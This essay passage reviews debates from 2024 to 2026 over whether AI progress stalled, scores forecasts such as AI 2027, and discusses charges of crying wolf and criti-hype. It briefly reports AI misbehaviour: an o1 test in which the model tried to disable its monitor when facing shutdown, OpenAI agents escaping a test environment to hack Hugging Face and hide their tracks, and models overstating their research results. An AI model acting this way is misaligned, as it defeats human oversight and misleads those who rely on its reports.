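That November the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and its rivals were changing strategy because making models bigger no longer improved them as much. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, made a similar point. Many articles then announced that AI had hit a wall, the journalist Garrison Lovely recounts in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. TIME noted that Sutskever would benefit if size mattered less, because his new company had less money and computing power than its competitors. Marcus told the magazine that he had been warning of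 a wall since 2022.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted part of the plateau claim. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted in December, Clark agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But developers had found that they could also use computing power to let a finished model work longer on each question. OpenAI's o3 model, announced that month, did this, and Clark thought progress might even have sped up.

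Piper reported in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that most of the researchers she asked expected AI's impact to grow over the next few years, whether or not making models bigger kept improving them, because companies had barely begun to use existing models. She thought people who disliked AI, often for good reasons, too easily concluded that it was useless. She also said sceptics had predicted far more slowdowns than had occurred.

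This is a good reply to someone who thinks AI is a fad, but it does little to support the case for AI risk. If models never improved again, they could still change office work, fill the internet with rubbish and put illustrators out of a job, but they would be much less likely to escape human control. The argument relevant to catastrophe is the one Piper made in August, that the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet.

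Casey Newton was harsher about the sceptics in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and put himself in the second camp. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice as evidence that AI was real. His evidence of danger came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When information in the tests indicated that the model would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in 5% of cases. Newton conceded that OpenAI had given the model free rein to misbehave and that the result was probably no reason to panic.

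He accused the first camp of focusing on what AI did worst while engineers improved what it did best. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 got them right. Marcus replied that developers may have trained the newer models on those very questions, and that the models still missed slight variations. He also rejected the idea that past growth guaranteed future growth: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't."

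Marcus thinks the technology is wildly overhyped, but he also wants a dedicated regulator because nobody can guarantee that these systems are honest or harmless. Newton agreed with him about the regulator. Advocates who assume that everyone who doubts the technology opposes safety rules will turn away some allies.

Lovely, author of the newsletter Obsolete, wrote in June 2024 that there had been only marginal improvements since GPT-4. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, published in January 2025, he said he now thought he had been wrong, though most people that winter were changing their minds in the opposite direction. He noted that almost three years had separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, but OpenAI announced o3 about three and a half months after its predecessor, with large gains on tests. The gains were mostly in technical subjects such as mathematics and programming, so people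 who used chatbots for everyday questions hardly saw them.

If Lovely was right, advocates also faced a problem, because voters who cannot see AI improving have to take someone's word for it. The people best placed to describe the improvement often work for the companies selling AI.

### The charge of crying wolf

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo dismissed the fear of extinction as typical of new technologies. She said everything "from trains to electricity" had once seemed to someone like the end of the world. The journalist Kevin Roose, who was moderating, said safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

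Guo's examples are poor. No serious person proposed a way for trains to destroy the world, though Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting and speed could drive passengers mad, and newspapers warned of lunatics in the carriages. After an overhead wire killed a lineman, John Feeks, in 1889, New Yorkers reasonably feared electrocution and demanded that companies bury their wires.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the idea and were confident it was wrong. There is no similar agreement that fears about AI are wrong, since many leading researchers share them.

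People often compare warnings about AI risk to the millennium bug because experts were concerned and almost nothing happened on 1 January 2000. By then, programmers had spent more than a decade correcting software that stored years as two digits. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary, because some countries that did little also had few failures. Programmers knew how to fix the bug, but nobody has an agreed method for making a superintelligent system behave as intended.

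Genetic engineering would be a better example for critics to cite. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They feared epidemics rather than extinction. The accidents they feared did not happen, and the authorities later relaxed most of the early restrictions. The biologists themselves largely withdrew their warning after doing research that lowered their estimate of the danger.

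Roose's charge concerned AI itself, and it is stronger if advocates have made specific forecasts of catastrophe that have already failed. Around the time of the summit, one safety advocate asked on Twitter for examples and received none that clearly qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic to AI safety, so this was a weak search. Some of the examples that critics often cite are not failed forecasts of catastrophe. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043.

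Some proposals look overcautious in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls on models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, Llama 2, without disaster. Advocates are right that recommending a precaution is different from predicting a catastrophe. But a legislator who agreed to such a limit and then saw companies exceed it safely would want to know why the next limit was better.

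The advocate who ran the search accepted that the charge would become fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, which is a clearer test than most people on either side have set themselves.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that the reasoning models behind the recent gains had a basic weakness. They gave models four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

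Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They still failed when given the method for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not reason in a way that generalized to harder problems, and Marcus cited the paper as support for his earlier claims.

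Alex Lawsen and the AI model Claude Opus 4 replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues required a full list of moves, and the main models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. If a move took ten tokens, for example, a solution for 12 disks would need about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks would need about 82,000, which is over the limit. A model might also fail on somewhat smaller towers if it predicted that the list would be very long and stopped.

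*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was a more careful reply. It reproduces some of the results before criticising them, and calls the work sloppy and its conclusions overstated, though no more so than the average paper at a machine-learning conference. One reader compared the test to asking an applicant for a secretarial job to copy out *Crime and Punishment* in 15 minutes on five sheets of paper.

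The post also said that one of the puzzles was impossible. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and no solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. A reader then pointed to an appendix suggesting that the researchers might have used a larger boat for the harder versions. The author agreed that, if so, the paper was somewhat better than the post had suggested.

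In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the first reply "an error-ridden joke", pointing out that it contained mathematical mistakes and that Lawsen had since admitted he had not meant it as a serious refutation. Many people who wanted the Apple paper to be wrong had already shared it as a serious refutation. The objection about output limits is still reasonable, but sharing the reply had made them easy to mock.

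The dispute also had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Most people would make a mistake somewhere if they wrote out 1,023 moves by hand, so they would sensibly write a short computer program instead. Whether an AI system could cause harm depends on what it can achieve with such tools, which the Apple experiment did not measure.

*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* describes the paper as the latest in 60 years of claims about what neural networks fundamentally cannot do. A long run of failed claims is some reason to doubt the next one. But Roose's complaint about safety advocates and Piper's joke about slowdowns have the same form. Advocates who dismiss Marcus because AI overcame earlier supposed limits can hardly object when listeners dismiss AGI forecasts because earlier predicted dates passed without AGI. In both cases, listeners do better to look at what each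 person predicted and how confidently.

### GPT-5 and the "reverse DeepSeek moment"

The disappointment over GPT-5 that August drew the most detailed factual replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, compared it with the excitement over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January. DeepSeek's r1 model was good but well behind the best American ones. People overrated it because they had heard it cost only six million dollars and because it came in an attractive free app. He argued that the reverse happened with GPT-5, when a faulty launch and an ambitious name made people underrate models that were the best of their kind.

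Lovely argued that journalists were using tests on which a large gain was no longer possible. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so no later model could gain more than 14 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of real programming problems, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%, according to Obsolete. He also found that the *Financial Times* had quoted only half of a statement by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Brundage had told the newspaper that it made sense to focus on applications rather than abstract ideas like AGI, and that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper added the second part after he complained.

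A sceptic could accept all these figures and still ask why OpenAI had not released a much larger model after more than two years and billions of dollars. It may have tried and found the gains too small. Sam Altman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gave a different explanation. He said OpenAI was short of chips and a giant model would have disappointed the many customers who could not use it, so the company built one that was cheap to run. Outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was right. Test scores show how far models have come, but they are weaker evidence of whether the next improvement will cost ten times as much.

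Mowshowitz thought progress toward AGI might stall, perhaps indefinitely, and objected only to people who said they now knew that it would. He mainly feared that the government would stop preparing for AGI because of a bad product launch.

Other advocates worried that officials' concern had come to depend on product launches. ChatGPT had alarmed people because anyone could try it and be amazed. The reasoning models that followed were a bigger advance in some ways, but only people with technical knowledge could tell. More dull releases were bound to come, and officials who became alarmed after each impressive model and relaxed after each dull one would never plan for anything that took years.

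### Twenty interviews in late 2025

For a December 2025 feature in *MIT Technology Review*, Lovely asked 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety whether the setbacks had changed their views. They included Hinton, Toner, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. According to Obsolete, most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year, but none had given up the case. They generally regarded the talk of a bubble as a temporary obstacle.

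Some advocates were relieved, including the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who said, "Thank God we have more time." Others were more worried about the US government. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse, and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Lovely thought advocates were close to contradicting themselves, because they were relieved that AGI seemed further off but frustrated that officials were acting as though it was.

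Someone who moves the expected arrival of AGI from 2030 to 2033 can be glad of the three extra years and still worry that officials are behaving as if they had gained thirty. Russell's remark that the case "isn't about imminence" fits this view, though many of those Lovely interviewed also stressed that changes in timelines matter a great deal. Toner pointed out that even the lengthened timelines were far shorter than those most experts once held.

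The interviews cannot show how many people the events of 2025 had persuaded to stop worrying. Lovely chose well-known people who were working on AI safety at the time, so anyone who had stopped worrying and left the field would not have been on his list. Even a random sample of 20 would have been too small. If one advocate in ten had stopped worrying, a sample of that size would include none of them about 12% of the time. It would be better to ask everyone who signed a public warning in 2023 whether they are still worried.

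Committed AI safety advocates also have reasons to keep their views, since their jobs, friendships and reputations may depend on the cause. But most of them reported moving their timelines in the direction their critics had urged, which they would have had little reason to do if they were simply defending a position.

### Sales pitches and incidents in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, some critics were focusing less on the pace of progress than on the motives behind the warnings. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that when AI insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, argued in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026) that rogue technology will not kill anyone but that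 the AI bubble threatens the world's financial stability.

The socialist magazine Jacobin also published a reply that month. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) responded to the charge of "criti-hype", criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology's power and so helps to spread them. Leigh Phillips pointed to an incident that had already happened, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, reached the internet against explicit instructions, and worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to cover their tracks.

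An advocate who cites an incident like this doesn't have to defend a predicted date. The incident would remain on the record even if AI shares fell by 90%, and it would still be awkward for a company that had promised its agents were under control. But it shows only that present systems can evade restrictions, and a critic can accept that without believing that future systems will threaten everyone.

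Phillips was writing in support of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who had just announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety system. A month later, Casar helped introduce the House resolution against bailing out AI companies. He evidently thought AI could be both a financial bubble and a danger to humanity, so at least one politician makes the distinction Piper asked for in 2024.

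Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the charge about motives with a survey. In 2024 Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The median estimate was therefore at least 10%, up from 5% in the similar 2023 survey, though differences in wording may explain part of the gap. The survey is strong evidence that researchers without company ties share the worry, but it does not show that they are right, and academics may have picked up some of their expectations from the companies.

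After a prominent resignation in September 2026, many Twitter accounts began attacking people who warn about AI as agents of a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks because they wanted AI left unregulated. He acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves suspicion.

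Johnston's reply belongs to none of the four kinds because it concerns who is making the claim rather than whether it is true. It may help readers decide whom to trust, but if both sides spend their time investigating each other's funding, readers won't learn whether AI is dangerous.

### Where the replies conflict

The four main kinds of reply are vulnerable to different evidence.

| Reply | Who gave it | What would count against it |
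|---|---|---|
| AI has not stalled | Platformer, thezvi, Obsolete | Independent tests that show little or no improvement for a year or more |
| The danger does not depend on the hype | Piper, Phillips | Good evidence that developers cannot build very capable AI, or can easily control it |
| A delay is welcome | Piper, Ladish | Signs that nobody is using the extra time to prepare |
| The forecast has changed | Most of those Lovely interviewed | A habit of postponing the date without asking why |

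An advocate may be consistent in saying both that AI is advancing as fast as ever and that it is a relief to have more time. On METR's measure, GPT-5 managed programming tasks of a little over two hours, so reaching tasks that take a month of working hours would require about six more doublings. That would take about two years if each doubling took four months, and about three years if each took six. A forecaster who had expected the faster rate would be right to move the date back by a year, even though progress would still be extremely fast. But this takes some length to explain, and a hostile journalist can suggest a contradiction just by quoting the two statements together.

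Advocates' arguments about money are harder to reconcile. Newton treated the companies' spending plans as a sign that they had "already seen something real", while Piper told citizens and policymakers to separate the fate of investors' bets from the question of where AI was heading. Both were replying to sceptics in 2024, and a reader could easily have agreed with both, but after a bust the two replies would conflict. Newton had other evidence, and he noted that investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong. But an advocate who had relied mainly on the spending would be as exposed as the advisers Leicht describes, who played up the largest investment figures.

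Test scores can create a similar dependence on the companies. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the documents companies publish with a new model are advertising for customers and investors, and criticises advocates who repeat them with little scrutiny. Marcus goes further in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, saying that such advocates have often made the hype worse. An advocate who wants to show that AI has not stalled will be tempted to quote the developer's figures, because they come out first and look best. But an advocate who quotes them will find it harder to claim later that the warning never depended on what the companies said. Results from outside testers such as METR arrive later, but advocates can still cite them after a company's reputation collapses.

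## How the forecasts of both sides have held up

Someone who trusts neither the AI companies nor their critics can still check what each side predicted. Roose's charge of crying wolf and Piper's complaint about imaginary slowdowns both concern track records, and by December 2026 enough dates had passed to score some of the predictions. A fair score needs a specific claim, a date, and some idea of how confident the forecaster was. The best-known forecast of fast progress included all three, but many people still misread it.

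### What "AI 2027" predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems first help with programming, then take over AI research, and become superintelligent in 2027. It includes figures for test scores, revenue and computing power so that people could check it later.

*AI 2027* set out a timeline that its writers did not think was more likely than not. One of them, Scott Alexander, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* at the launch that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, there was about a one in five chance that AI would advance at least that quickly.

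The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median usually falls after the mode, sometimes by years, as in this invented example.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
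| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 9% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031 | 7% | 61% |
| 2032 | 6% | 67% |
| Later or never | 33% | |

The forecast's mode is 2027 and its median is 2030. A reporter who quotes the mode one year and the median the next will announce a three-year delay, even though the forecast has not changed.

The median also moves later as years pass without AGI, even with no other new evidence. If AGI does not arrive in 2026 or 2027, the forecaster removes the 23% she had put on those years, which leaves 77%. Half of that is 38.5%, and the years from 2028 to 2031 add up to only 38%, so her new median is 2032. That is two years later than her old median, even though she had thought it 77% likely that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2027.

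### How journalists reported the revisions

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the AI 2027 authors' median dates for AI that beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and that of Eli Lifland, another author, moved from 2031 to January 2035. These delays were small compared with earlier moves in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median had been roughly 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's had been 2060 in 2021.

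The news stories followed the December 2025 release of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier forecasting models had. *Inc* then ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". AI Futures Project found three kinds of mistake in coverage by *Inc*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some stories implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Most compared the mode of the old forecast with the median, or something close to it, of a new one. Most also attributed to Kokotajlo a result the model had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

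The group accepted part of the blame, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It had also put a year in the title, and few people who read a headline will look for the probability distribution behind it.

Mistakes about the forecasts were still appearing in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years are wrong, and the report was also out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had announced in April that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Voss presented the supposed delay alongside a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, so a reader would have taken it as one more sign that the field was retreating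 from short timelines.

Other critics condemned the whole record. The writer Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes with approval, wrote that "the prognostications of the doomer community have been, nearly without exception, wrong". The snow experiments found that changing a forecast lowers trust somewhat even when people report it accurately, but readers can check Mock's claim against the scenario's figures.

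### How the scenario scored

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, starting 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this period would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

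AI 2027 overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. It predicted a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but the real lead was two months at most.

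Forecasters in general made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected higher test scores than the models achieved. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, according to AI Futures Project. The common view that believers in AI overlook the technology's limits and exaggerate the business was therefore right only about the technology in 2025.

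The authors graded their own predictions, which left them room to be generous. On the length of programming tasks that AI could handle, for example, the scenario scored either 104% or 66%, and the lower score compares reality with a graph they originally published that contained an error. But their headline figure was unflattering, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given them 75%. The 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research, one of the lowest marks, was also harsh. In a reply to a critique at Second Thoughts, one author explained that it mostly reflected a lower estimate of where that speed-up had started, rather than slow growth since.

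Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, graded the scenario again in August and raised its score to between 70% and 90%. They also admitted two clear misses. The scenario had expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. Their largest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, since results from the survey they had chosen to measure this had not changed. They may have picked a poor measure, as they suggest, but the result fits polls in which people worry about AI and still rank it below other problems.

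FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, studied the authors' models before publication and concluded that AI would develop more slowly than the models predicted. A year later, it wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

### The reversal of November 2026

The forecasters then found that they might have been too cautious. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

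Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the use of AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put this measure five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the authors now think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

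That is a large change to base mainly on one report, and the report's estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

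The forum writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offered another explanation for why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. OpenAI's models had a similar jump in 2024, when they began improving about twice as fast after the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have gained from the same training technique a year later, in which case its jump need not lead to another.

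Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings at first but came to think people were reading too much into them. The findings concern the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines accept may come soon. These people doubt that an AI superb at AI research would quickly become superb at everything else, because it would need data from fields where collecting it is slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

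In about ten months, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from December 2030 to roughly the end of 2027. The authors have been open about every change, and readers can fairly conclude that they are honest and that their latest date is too changeable to plan around.

### Predictions of a plateau

In August 2025, Newport asked whether AI was then "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He also made two claims that can be tested, unlike the question itself. The first was that returns were diminishing from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The second was that extra training of finished models would not produce the continued large leaps that AI executives were promising.

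OpenAI's records now show that he was largely right about the past. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining alone. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of what comes next are, and a perplexity of 2 means they are, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Kokotajlo had noticed the same slowdown, which was one reason he moved his median to 2028.

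Newport was wrong about what would follow. From February 2026, log perplexity fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast as before. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and was now falling by about 14%. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the rapid decline may not last, but the earlier slow decline was due to a temporary problem at one company, not a limit of the method.

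Perplexity is an incomplete measure because it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). METR has also noted that broader capability indices show no break like OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

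Mathematics is better evidence against a plateau, because a proof is either correct or not. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how, in October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard questions. He reports in a later post that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had been trying to prove for more than four decades. If AI did plateau "for a while," as Newport forecast, the plateau lasted little more than a year at most.

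Marcus made a more specific prediction. In the summer of 2025 he drafted a list of weaknesses in large language models. The models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. They made things up, struggled with planning and unfamiliar situations, and could not estimate how likely their own answers were to be true. He wrote that expecting solutions to all of these within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends between the summers of 2027 and 2028, so his prediction is not yet due.

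His forecast may well come true, partly because he made it easy to defend. One remaining weakness would be enough to confirm it, and he did not say how rarely a model must misread a clock before that problem counts as solved. But he also wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. Whether or not that was accurate in 2025, it was badly out of date by the end of 2026.

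An October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives Marcus some support. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results, which is consistent with Marcus's complaint about self-knowledge. The test is also a reason for caution about "AI 2027", since AI would have to invent such methods routinely to take over AI research.

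In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Piper (2025) reviewed people's predictions for 2025 and was struck by how badly those based on feelings about AI had done. She again criticised people who assume AI is useless because they dislike it, and was almost as hard on technology enthusiasts who assumed it would smoothly enrich everyone. Piper had been criticising talk of slowdowns since 2024, so her choice of failed predictions deserves the same suspicion as the "AI 2027" team's grading of its own forecasts. Her explanation does not fit Marcus or Newport very well, since both gave technical reasons.

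She preferred a chart based on work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It showed three possibilities for American income per person in 2034: ten times its present level, zero because everyone was dead, or its usual trend. These range so widely that the chart is nearly impossible to prove wrong. She called it almost comically unhelpful but more honest than most forecasts.

### Predictions of a crash

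Few people who predicted a crash gave a date. Hiltzik told readers in August 2025 to prepare for a crash but did not say when it would come. Remmelt bet, at odds of five to one in his favor, that a crash would come by the end of 2026, and he has almost certainly lost. At those odds, the bet was worth making for anyone who thought the chance was above one in six, so losing it does not show he was wrong unless he was much more confident than that.

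For most of this period, investors who ignored the warnings did well. S&P Global (2026) found that the largest American companies with a stake in AI were still beating the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. The steep falls came in the autumn. Most fund managers expected spending cuts by the spring, and that deadline has not yet passed.

The failure of the plateau predictions is little evidence of whether a crash will come. METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November and OpenAI published its pretraining record on 22 November, during the worst month for AI shares in years. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly grew in the two months to the end of November, although its models had been improving quickly. A company can build a much better model and still earn too little from it to repay its loans, particularly if rivals release equally good ones within weeks. A financing bust would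 not make critics right that AI would stop improving, even if they also predicted that investors would lose money.

### Claims that have failed, held or are not yet due

Several forecasts put AGI in 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and leaves open its main claim, AGI by 2027. It rates revenue as well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion.

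Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, expects this forecast to have been clearly proved wrong by mid-2027. Redwood expected that AI might make engineering inside AI companies about twice as fast by early 2027. If METR is right that overall progress at Anthropic has already doubled in speed, Redwood may have been too cautious, because speeding up all of AI research is harder than speeding up engineering.

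| Claim | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI progress will keep pace with "AI 2027" | Behind through August 2026, and perhaps ahead on research speed-up since |
| Superintelligence in 2027, the authors' most likely year in April 2025 | Not yet due |
| AGI by 2027 (Aschenbrenner) and "powerful AI" by early 2027 (Anthropic) | Not yet due |
| Pretraining was giving small gains in 2025 (Newport) | Held |
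| No more large leaps for a while (Newport) | Failed |
| Models will not overcome all the listed weaknesses by 2027 or 2028 (Marcus) | Not yet due, and likely to hold |
| A deep crash by the end of 2026 (Remmelt) | Almost certainly failed |

The Brier score offers a simple way to compare forecasters when 2027 ends. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AI that beats top experts a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and a sceptic gives it 5%. The first scores 0.25 whether or not it arrives, while the sceptic scores 0.0025 if it does not and 0.9025 if it does. A single result would not prove either of them a good forecaster, so their records on smaller questions, such as test scores and revenue, would still matter.

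The "AI 2027" forecasts became somewhat harder to score in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that they now describe what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down in 2027, as several company leaders have proposed, and superintelligence does not arrive, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

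## When AI companies issue the warnings

People who see a warning as advertising have little reason to check the forecaster's record. They judge the warning by whether the product turns out as promised. A bust would therefore do the most damage to warnings that people associate with AI companies. If AI shares collapsed, Anthropic's statements about how dangerous its models might become would look like part of a failed sales pitch, and academics who had said similar things might lose credibility too.

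### Criti-hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism of a technology that repeats the hype about it. For example, a company might announce that its software will soon do all human work, and a critic might agree but call it a disaster. Readers then hear twice that the software is enormously powerful, the second time from someone with no obvious reason to flatter the company.

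The charge of criti-hype assumes that the company's boast is false. If the software is as powerful as the company says, the critic is reporting a fact, even if that helps the company's sales. Anyone who dismisses a warning as criti-hype still has to show that its claim about AI is inflated.

Marcus applies the charge to people who announced that AGI was near. He argues that they wanted to slow AI down but gave the companies free publicity, which made the companies rich on a promise they had not kept and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation. His example is Anthropic's quarrel with Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control, and Hegseth signed a looser contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that hype made Hegseth more aggressive. He also worries about a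 "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive", because he thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

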